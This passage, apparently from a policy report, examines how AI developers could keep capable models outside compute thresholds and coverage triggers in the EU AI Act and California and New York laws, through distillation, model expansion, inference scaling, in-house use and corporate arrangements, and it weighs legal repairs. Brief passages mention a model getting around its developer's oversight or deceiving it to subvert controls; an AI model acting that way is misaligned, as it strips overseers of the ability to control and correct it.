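A floor would also let developers plan their training around it. A developer could pre-train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 14 per cent, for an actual total of about 1.08 × 10^26, and the model would still count as below the American threshold. The present rule, which counts every operation of fine-tuning, is simpler and harder to exploit.

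Evidence from 2025 suggests that very large-scale post-training is an unpromising way to stay below a compute threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites claims that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to develop Grok 4. He puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, enough on its own to cross the American threshold, and finds little sign that it improved the model much. He calls this evidence inconclusive, but suspects that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for frontier models. A developer who needs gains that require this much post-training will have a large compute total. Early post-training gains that took little compute, like o1's, are harder to regulate with a threshold because they add so little to the total.

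### Reusing an existing model

Developers can also reuse what an earlier model has learned instead of repeating the work. Distillation is the main way to do this with language models. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may go on to outperform it. In reincarnation, a developer shortens a new agent's training by using what an earlier agent learned.

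They conclude that reuse can cut training compute by up to about ten times. Kickstarted agents matched agents trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by 10 to 15 times when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but by only two to five times when the aim was to beat it. For distillation, they cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They also cite TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the early language model it learned from.

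The tenfold figure is rough because the paper assumes that a student a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the training compute, which is true only if both models train on the same number of tokens. Students also tend to lose some ability. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, another student of BERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. The paper's most direct comparison of compute at equal performance found that the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less, a saving of only two and a half times. For drafting purposes, ten is a plausible high figure for a good result, with wide variation around it.

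A model that would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch is at four times the European threshold. If reuse cuts the compute tenfold, a developer needs only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. In the American states, the model would be below the threshold even if trained from scratch, but the same saving would bring a run of 4 × 10^26 operations down to 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

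In Europe, whether the student stays below the threshold also depends on how the teacher contributed, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose the student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 6.7 trillion tokens, all written by the teacher. Training the student takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher uses 300 billion parameters for each token, writing the tokens takes about the same amount, and the total of 8 × 10^24 is still below the threshold. If it uses 500 billion, the total is about 1.07 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Most developers would mix the teacher's text with ordinary text, which would lower the total.

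In some distillation, the teacher model processes existing text instead of generating new text, and the student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Processing the text takes about as much compute as generating the same number of tokens. This compute probably counts under the Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission's example covers only generated samples.

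Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own total. Or it could divide the threshold by the expected saving for any model built through reuse, which would lower it to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The lower threshold would cover the student in the example. But if reuse had cut the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5, a student just above 10^24 FLOP would be no better than a model trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the ordinary European threshold.

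They argue that this would add only modestly to regulators' work, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They concede that the number could grow quickly because distillation takes few resources. A team of six, for example, used it to develop Orca.

Distillation has also become routine among the largest developers, usually for commercial reasons, so the fact that a company distilled a model is almost no evidence that it was trying to avoid a law. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Microsoft's phi-4 learned from data that GPT-4o helped to produce, and generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as all of phi-4's pre-training, which Epoch considers an extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2 used models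 to build practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Such environments shape what a model learns, but their contribution is hard to measure by counting generated tokens.

### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can train a small model, copy its parameters into part of a larger one and then train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained.

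Studies have reported compute savings of between 20 and 76 per cent from growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. One method used 45 per cent less compute to train a version of BERT and 22 per cent less for a version of GPT-2, in each case starting from a model half the size. Another saved about half, although training the initial small model took only 1 per cent of the total compute. A third saved 76 per cent on an image classifier, 60 per cent on a small GPT model and 39 per cent on BERT. The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the savings may not carry over to a frontier model.

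If enlarging a small model saves 50 per cent of the compute, a model that would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch takes 8 × 10^24, including the compute for the small model. That is below the European threshold of 10^25, and no current law adjusts for the saving. Current laws mostly prevent developers from staying below a threshold by splitting the compute between two runs. If the small model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and enlarging it took another 7 × 10^24, each run would be below the European threshold, but the AI Act adds them together. The state laws would do the same for a single developer, since enlarging a model is surely a "material modification".

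Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the threshold for enlarged models or, to be cautious, cutting it to a fifth. A special rule seems hard to justify. If the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 50 per cent saving equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and a 76 per cent saving equals less than a year and a half. A legislature that regularly revises its threshold will account for savings of this size without having to define enlargement, and its regulator won't have to find out how each developer chose a model's starting parameters.

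### Spending more computation on each answer

All three previous methods produce a better model for a given amount of training. A developer or user can also get better results from a weaker model by using more compute for each answer. The model may reason for longer, or produce many answers from which another program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at inference can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, general performance tends to level off. In mathematics and coding, where a program can often check an answer, the gains continue, and using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

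The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which a model tries a problem repeatedly. In one, making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as using five times the training compute. In a coding test, increasing attempts a thousandfold helped more than increasing training compute a hundredfold.

Other methods combine several models or add tools. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how researchers beat GPT-4o on a test of instruction following by passing answers between six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It is hard to say how much training compute a law should assign to such a group, since nobody trained it as one model.

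Neither the European nor the state total includes computation at inference. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference compute into the training compute it replaces and adding the result to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations at inference. If its developer uses 10^15 instead, they would treat the model as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Their text describes the increase in inference compute as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

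An early version of Ord's analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, it becomes comparable to a model trained with 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

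### What the extra inference costs

The price of this method can be roughly estimated. A developer who follows the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter and trains with 10^24 FLOP gets a model with about 91 billion parameters. Generating a token with it takes about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^14. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^25 FLOP of training cost $7 million to $10 million in 2024. At that price, 10^18 FLOP costs between 70 cents and a dollar.

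| Inference per answer, relative to normal | Comparable training compute, by the 0.7 rule | Cost per answer | Cost of a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 FLOP | Less than 0.02 cents | $130–180 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3–1.8 cents | $13,000–18,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 13–18 cents | $130,000–180,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.30–1.80 | $1.3–1.8 million |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | $13–18 | $13–18 million |

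The true costs could be several times higher because chips work less efficiently when generating text, or lower because computing has become cheaper since 2024. The last two rows apply at best to problems with checkable answers.

By this calculation, a company that serves a million answers a day, each using 10,000 times the normal inference compute, would spend about $500 million to $650 million a year. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take about as much computation as 550 million of those answers, so a popular service would soon save money by training the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that avoiding a threshold this way will be economical for developers.

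That reassurance doesn't apply to somebody who has only a few hard questions. Two hundred answers at the same setting would cost less than $400, or a few thousand dollars if the estimate is several times too low. A small company, a university group or a criminal could afford that. Ord makes a similar point about theft. Somebody who steals a model to run a large business still has to pay for the inference, but somebody who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a handful of very good answers, and extra inference lets more models supply them. So these laws mainly supervise large companies, which have the least reason to use this method, and don't cover the people who would find it most useful.

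### What inference scaling does to compute thresholds

Ord has become less pessimistic about thresholds. In February 2025 he wrote in the Forethought essay that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". In his October GovAI report, he repeats the example of a model at 10^24 FLOP performing like one at 10^27, but concludes only that inference scaling makes thresholds harder to use. Both publications present Ord's own analysis, so they shouldn't count as separate support for each other.

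He gives several reasons for keeping thresholds. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. Existing methods also eventually stop helping, and extending their benefits takes considerable research. The second reason may not hold for long, because OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Epoch AI agrees that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing among the biggest users of compute, and adds that a threshold only needs to identify the models that deserve scrutiny.

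This is a good argument for measuring compute in a law that follows the frontier. It doesn't justify any particular threshold, since several frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to McCandlish. It also gives little support to a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, because a model far behind the leaders can still cross that level with enough inference.

Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, so that a law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and any model above 10^24 that has been post-trained to make use of high inference. He worries that this would be complicated and make the boundary less clear. It would also have become very broad by now, since most developers train their main models to reason at length. Ord is more sceptical of counting inference compute toward the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose. In the Forethought version,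 he objects that a threshold should identify dangerous objects, whereas the amount of inference depends on how somebody uses them. The same downloaded model could be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it on another's, and its developer would have no way of knowing.

Laws can address inference more easily through the duties of developers they already cover. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, similarly required developers to describe in their safety protocols how they would test whether somebody could misuse a model by running it "with increased computational resources". The text that replaced that version has no such requirement.

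Developers can also use inference to improve training, which affects coverage differently because Ord expects the European count to include that inference. In his example, DeepMind let its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, search through thousands of possible moves before each turn, which made it play much better. DeepMind then trained the program to choose the same moves without the search, and repeated the process. By the end it could play at a professional level with no search. If developers can do the same with language models, which Ord considers uncertain, they will use enormous amounts of inference during training.

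The compute counted toward a model could still depend on how the developer organises the training. AlphaGo Zero's developers kept training the same program, so in a comparable case all the rounds would count toward one model. If a developer instead trained a new student from scratch in each round, each earlier model would be a teacher, and the Commission excludes the training of a teacher. The final model's total might then include only the last round, although the model's abilities depended on all of them.

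### Evidence that companies design products to a legal limit

The best-documented case comes from computer chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that passed both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia reduced its A100 chip's exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second and called the result the A800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

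Within about a month of the new rules, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering the chip in China and that the chip complied with them (Reuters, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*, 2022). It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. SemiAnalysis found that both chips performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work, and that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

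In October 2023, the US government stopped using exchange speed as a criterion and instead tested chips on total performance and performance density. Officials believed that the modified chips were nearly as good for training AI models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia could no longer sell the two chips to Chinese customers, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*. In *All In* (2023), Rhodium Group interpreted the revision as a warning to chip companies that the government would update the rules to cover any similar attempt. Nvidia nevertheless designed three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, with performance and density just inside the new limits, as SemiAnalysis reported soon afterwards.

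The regulator took a year to close the first gap, much longer than the company took to respond. The original test was also easy to avoid because it covered only chips that exceeded both limits. Nvidia could keep the processing performance and give up the feature that mattered less to its customers. A law on AI models that requires both high compute and high revenue has the same structure, so a developer can avoid it by staying below either threshold.

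The research on model thresholds contains no comparable case. Pistillo and Villalobos, Ord, Epoch AI and Harned all describe how a developer could keep a capable model below the threshold, but none documents a developer who made training choices in order to stay below it. Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP aren't an example either, since the company itself published that fact, attributed it to better algorithms and asked for a lower threshold.

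Developers may have had little reason to stay below the threshold. Export controls threatened hundreds of millions of dollars in Nvidia's sales. Crossing California's threshold of 10^26 operations mostly means filing more reports, which is a small burden for a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on computing. A law that required expensive audits or a licence would create a much stronger incentive. Avoidance would also be harder to see than it is with chips, because anyone can read a chip's specifications but developers rarely publish their training compute.

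Some evidence would show whether a developer stayed below the threshold to avoid the law or because it trained the model efficiently, if a regulator could get it. A planning document might list the threshold as the reason for stopping a run early. Across the industry, many training compute totals just below 10^26 and few just above it would be suspicious, because that number has no technical significance. A regulator could look for this pattern only if large developers reported the totals for all their main models, including those below the threshold.

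A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it between several data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that if data centres must identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, customers can avoid being identified by keeping their work at each one below that amount. This wouldn't change the model's legal total, which includes the computation at every site, but it would make a false total harder to expose. The essay, written shortly after o1 appeared, says the leading American companies are unlikely to try this and stresses that training across many sites is technically difficult.

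### How New York's distillation clause would have worked

New York is the only one of the three states to have passed a clause aimed at a particular training method. The New York State Senate text of June 2025 covered any model a developer made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the computing for the new model's final training run cost more than $5 million. The text defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities" through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer. Coverage therefore depended on the smaller model's abilities as well as its origin.

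At Clark's prices, $5 million bought between 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have cost $28 million to $40 million and met the cost condition. The student in the earlier European example, trained with 4 × 10^24, would have cost at most $4 million and been exempt. Only the final run counted towards the cost, so using the teacher to generate training data did not.

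A developer could have avoided the distillation clause in several ways. It could have used reinforcement learning with the teacher as a judge, which is arguably not the supervised learning that the clause covered. It could have trained a student as large as its teacher, because the clause covered only "smaller" students. It could also have used one student to train another. The clause applied only if the teacher's own training exceeded 10^26 operations, so a student of a student was exempt, however capable it was.

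The clause also did little about small companies, because the duties fell only on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled one excellent model for $30 million would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause would mostly have stopped the largest companies from moving their best abilities into models outside the law, which is still useful.

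In January 2026, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* predicted that the clause would survive the governor's negotiated amendments, with a $500 million revenue test added. The 2026 New York State Senate text instead repeals the entire earlier article, including the clause, and adopts California's definition.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it covers | What it misses | Innocent conduct it might catch |
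|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all of a developer's training for one model | Heavy fine-tuning and enlargement in stages | Compute that the developer saved, and work by other companies | Safety training and routine updates |
| Lower the threshold for methods that save compute | Reuse and enlargement | New methods, and savings larger than expected | Models that gained little from the method |
| Count the teacher's training | Students of large teachers | Students of several smaller teachers, unless their totals are combined | Small research models trained on a commercial model's answers |
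| Distillation clause | Capable students above a cost floor | Cheap students and other ways of learning from a teacher | Companies that distil only to reduce running costs |
| General anti-avoidance clause | Any method that a developer chose in order to avoid the law | Ordinary efficiency, and motives that nobody can prove | Companies whose budget happens to end near the threshold |

Adding up the computation from related training runs is the least controversial fix and is already largely in force. It causes few problems for developers who aren't trying to evade the threshold, because all the computation it counts went into the model. However, it can't count computation that a developer avoided using.

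Adjusting the threshold for each method becomes unmanageable when developers combine methods. Suppose a developer distils a model, which cuts training compute tenfold, enlarges it, which saves half, and then uses enough inference to replace a hundredfold increase in training. If the savings multiply, the American threshold for that model should be 2,000 times lower, at 5 × 10^22 operations. That is below the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Nobody has shown that the savings do multiply, and Epoch AI stresses how little researchers know about how these methods interact.

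Counting the teacher's training has the opposite fault, because it can give a trivial model a very high total. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a student that learned from a few thousand of its answers would be counted at more than five times the European threshold. A team like Orca's would have the same legal status as the company that built the teacher, possibly without knowing it. A distillation clause is better because it can require a minimum cost and a capable result. If a legislature revived New York's clause, it should include reinforcement learning from a teacher, drop the condition that the student be smaller, and also cover students of covered students. Someone would still have to decide what counts as similar capability, which is difficult to test.

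A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, would apply whatever method a developer used. The New York State Senate text in force from January 2027 has no such clause. A workable version would let the authority treat a model as covered if its developer organised the training mainly to stay below the threshold and the model performs about as well as covered ones. The performance condition is needed so that the clause doesn't cover a company that responded to the law by building a weaker model, which is a good outcome. If the clause didn't also consider the developer's purpose, it would in effect be a capability threshold, and every efficient developer would have to wonder whether it applied.

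Proving the main purpose would be difficult, because distillation, reasoning training and smaller models nearly always have a sound commercial explanation too. A company could also give only that explanation in its planning documents. The clause would probably succeed in a few blatant cases, such as a run that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations on a lawyer's advice and resumed under another name. Since developers couldn't predict exactly what the clause covers, it would be fairer if a decision imposed duties from the date it was made, with fines reserved for companies that then ignored it or had lied about their compute.

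## Release and company arrangements that avoid coverage

Whatever model it trains, a developer can also arrange the release, the company or the product so that fewer duties apply. Most duties start with a legal event, such as giving customers access, so a developer can delay or avoid a duty by avoiding the event. Developers already use several of these arrangements, but they have commercial and security reasons for them, and the known examples don't show an attempt to escape a safety law.

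### The events that start the duties

| Event | Law | Duties that start | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to train a frontier model | SB 53 | Incident reporting and whistleblower rules; a risk framework if the developer is large | Have an independent company train the model |
| Making the model available to a third party | SB 53 | Transparency report | Keep the model in-house, or let outsiders only evaluate it |
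| Using the model internally | SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, if the developer is large | Stay below the revenue line |
| Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | AI Act | Documentation, plus risk duties for systemic-risk models | Offer the model only outside the EU |
| Putting an AI system into service in the EU | AI Act | Duties for the system, and arguably for the model inside it | Keep the system away from staff in the EU |

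New York's law relies on nearly the same events as California's, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the technical meanings of the two European terms in detail. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service applies only to AI systems and means supplying one for first use, including the provider's own use in the Union.

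The European Commission expects providers to notify it of a systemic-risk model while training is under way. But the AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A developer that never intends to do either can argue that it has no duty to notify the Commission.

### Keeping a model in-house

Developers routinely use their models themselves before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. A company could also never release a model and use it only internally, for example to speed up its own research.

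The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made the legal status of unreleased models more pressing, because OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. Andrš (2026) starts from that finding in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

At first sight, the Act's text goes against her. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

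The argument for coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is of little use to a company's staff until someone connects it to an interface, files and tools, and the result is normally an AI system. The European Commission says that AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and constitute a system. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. If a developer gives its staff in Dublin a coding agent, the model inside the agent would therefore come under the Act.

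Recital 97 makes an exception for a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the model must not pose systemic risk, which would exclude the models that matter most here. Even if an in-house model is below the systemic-risk threshold, a company that uses it to write much of the code for its commercial products would struggle to argue that this work isn't essential to them.

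A second argument for coverage is that "placing on the market", read broadly, includes use in the provider's own business. Pistillo finds some support for this reading in the Commission's guidelines, which list a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement. But he finds the argument from recital 97 more persuasive, because the broad reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

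A developer could answer that a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, and that Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting a model into service. It could add that a model used only for research isn't yet a general-purpose model under Article 3(63), so the rule in recital 97 never applies to it. Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover in-house systems built on narrow models while exempting those built on the most capable ones.

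The Act's research exemptions are narrower than they look. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 keeps other systems used in research under the Act and treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small in scale and conducted under controlled conditions. A model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, would probably qualify for the exemption, but a general-purpose model that helps to design its commercial successor would not. He concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is a very large scientific project, and that basic research can end up in products.

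Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo thinks the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. OpenAI could try to rely on it if the company was still testing its internal model at the time of the break-in.

A more practical way to avoid coverage is to keep internal use outside the EU. A provider's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union". A developer could let staff in San Francisco use a model and block access from its offices in Paris and Dublin, with little disruption to the business. Article 2(1)(c) partly addresses this by covering systems whose output is used in the EU, which could include research results that American staff send to European colleagues. But that clause refers to systems, and the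 duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models.

Pistillo concludes that the question is still open, which fits Andrš's cautious "may". The better reading seems to be that the Act covers a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use through an agent for commercial work, and this matches the Commission's published view. It is hard to see how the Act's duties for models would apply to a model used only in American offices.

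### California's duties for internal use

SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it expressly mentions internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its risk framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send summaries of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office.

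However, the office receives only a summary, not the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York gives officials an independent way to check the summary. They also criticise a clause that requires developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", because neither state defines "extensively". A company could run a model for months in a growing number of teams without deciding that extensive use had begun. The regular summaries don't depend on that word, so this weakness affects the timing of the review more than the reporting.

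California's incident rules also apply to in-house models, but they might not cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. If nobody was hurt and the damage was modest, the developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

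European officials might learn more than California's about an in-house model if the Act applies. Kwon and Casper read the EU's code of practice as requiring a detailed report on a model only when a company places it on the market. For in-house models, they expect European officials to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. But if internal use counts as market placement under recital 97, the company should have to provide the detailed report too.

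The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have a different gap. Its ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so it would not cover in-house use. The bill would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even for unreleased models, but officials would have to know that an in-house model existed before they could request them.

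### Withholding a model from one jurisdiction

Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) explains that the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, but only if they place a model on the market or put a system into service in the EU. A developer that sells a model only in America and Asia therefore has no duties for it under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, though it gives up European revenue. If it launches the model in the EU later, the duties start then.

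The model can still reach Europe through another company's product. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of its model on the EU market, a company that nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells it there becomes the model's provider. This closes a gap in responsibility, but it puts the duties on a company that may know little about how the developer trained the model. An exclusion in the developer's terms of use is also not enough if the developer supplies European customers in practice. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems discuss the limits of such terms, although the rules for those systems are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

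Withholding a model from a single American state would achieve much less. New York's law applies if a developer trains, deploys or operates the model even partly in the state, so avoiding it would require the developer to block customers there and to train and operate the model elsewhere. The developer would still have nearly the same duties in California and Illinois.

A late European release is weak evidence that a company was avoiding the AI Act. Data protection, copyright and competition law can also delay a launch, as can translation or a shortage of chips.

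### Limiting a model to selected partners

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected, vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The company said it wanted to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and give defenders time to adapt. The commentary describes this as a way to comply with the AI Act, because guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted users.

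Releasing a model only to selected partners normally doesn't avoid coverage. The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying one company in the EU can be enough to place a model on the market, even free of charge. In California, making the model available to one third party is enough to require the transparency report. A developer that chose only partners outside the EU would escape the European duties for the same reason as one that withheld the model from Europe.

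SB 53 doesn't count access as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could call its partners testers and postpone the report. That would be reasonable for a security firm that spends two weeks looking for flaws, but hard to defend for a bank that runs the model every day on its own software and pays by the token. The law doesn't set a time limit or a maximum number of testers, so cases in between would depend on contracts and records of use.

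### Presenting a new model as an update

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model as well as for a new one, so a developer can't avoid the report just by calling a new model version 5.1. But the developer has a lot of freedom to decide which modifications are substantial. Kwon and Casper describe a model that changes a little every day through fine-tuning and new tools, which lets the company dismiss each change as minor even though the total change is large.

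Suppose each of four monthly updates raises a model's score on a test of cyberattack skills by 3 percentage points. If the developer compares each update with the one before and reports only changes of 5 points or more, it never has to publish a new report, although the score has risen by 12 points. Comparing each update with the last version it reported on would solve this, but the statute doesn't require it.

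A large frontier developer at least has to publish its criteria in its risk framework, so outsiders can see whether they are lax, and the state can fine the developer for failing to follow them. A smaller frontier developer has no framework, so it can make the same judgement without publishing its criteria.

A model's name matters even less in Europe. The Commission counts further training towards the same model and treats a new large pre-training run as the start of a new one, so a provider can't turn a new model into an old one by relabelling it. The code of practice also requires an updated report when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that changes, such as new tools or more inference compute, have materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. Kwon and Casper object that the provider makes this judgement too.

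Frequent updates suit customers, who can infer from a version number such as 5.1 that their existing software will probably still work. Developers' habit of releasing many minor versions therefore isn't evidence that they are trying to avoid coverage.

### Open-weight exemptions

The European Commission says providers may be exempt from certain obligations under the AI Act if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and meet transparency conditions. The main benefit, under Article 53(2), is that these providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model.

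The same article excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption. Publishing the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore doesn't remove the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The exemption matters more when a developer has kept a capable model below 10^25 FLOP, for example through distillation. An open release at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would avoid the presumption of systemic risk and most of the documentation. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

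SB 53 has no open-weight exemption. Publishing the weights makes a model available to third parties, so a frontier developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it releases them. Many companies release open models to attract users or outside contributors, so the choice of an open licence is weak evidence of how they view the law.

### Older models and transitional dates

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A company could benefit from this deadline by continuing to develop an old model instead of releasing a new one.

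The Commission's treatment of later training as part of the same model could help a company delay compliance. For example, a provider might start selling a model in June 2025 that was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 2026. The new total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, and the model may be far more capable, but the provider can argue that it is still the model from June 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could reply that the later date was meant to give providers time to deal with past work, not to shelter a large new training programme. The transitional provision doesn't mention later modifications.

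This way of avoiding coverage will end in eight months, and developers already can't use it for a new pre-training run. A future law can avoid the problem by ending the transition early for any model whose training compute grows by more than a set percentage after the law takes effect.

California's law has no similar date, but a developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model released before 1 January 2026 until it changes the model substantially. The developer may still be covered, since the law's definition of a developer includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

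### Revenue, affiliates and separate companies

A company can also reduce its duties under SB 53 by keeping its revenue below $500 million. The test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, but it doesn't count investment. A new company could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on chips and train a model using far more than 10^26 operations. If it had no revenue yet, it would owe only the lighter duties, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

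A large company cannot avoid coverage simply by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary, because SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Two sister companies with revenue of $300 million each therefore exceed the revenue threshold together. If a company with billions in revenue buys a small frontier developer, the natural reading is that the developer becomes large at once, because the buyer's revenue from the preceding year counts toward the developer's total.

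The definition of an affiliate sets no percentage for control. An investor might own 30 per cent of a developer, supply all its computing power and sell its models, yet be unable to direct it, in which case the investor's revenue would probably not count. Such partnerships usually have obvious commercial purposes, so a regulator would have to look at voting rights and contracts to see who makes the decisions.

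Outsourced training is a harder case. Suppose a retailer with $10 billion in revenue pays an independent laboratory with $40 million in revenue to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory is a frontier developer, but not a large one. The retailer might also be a frontier developer, since it arguably "initiated the training", but it could reply that the laboratory chose the method and used the computing power. If that argument succeeded, neither company would owe the fuller duties of a large frontier developer. A clause covering anyone who pays for a training run and receives the model would make clear that the retailer is covered.

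The AI Act already has such a rule. Its definition of a provider, which Pistillo quotes, includes a company that has someone else develop a model and places it on the market under its own name. The European presumption also has no revenue test, so low sales don't help a new or divided company avoid it.

### A developer with $480 million in revenue

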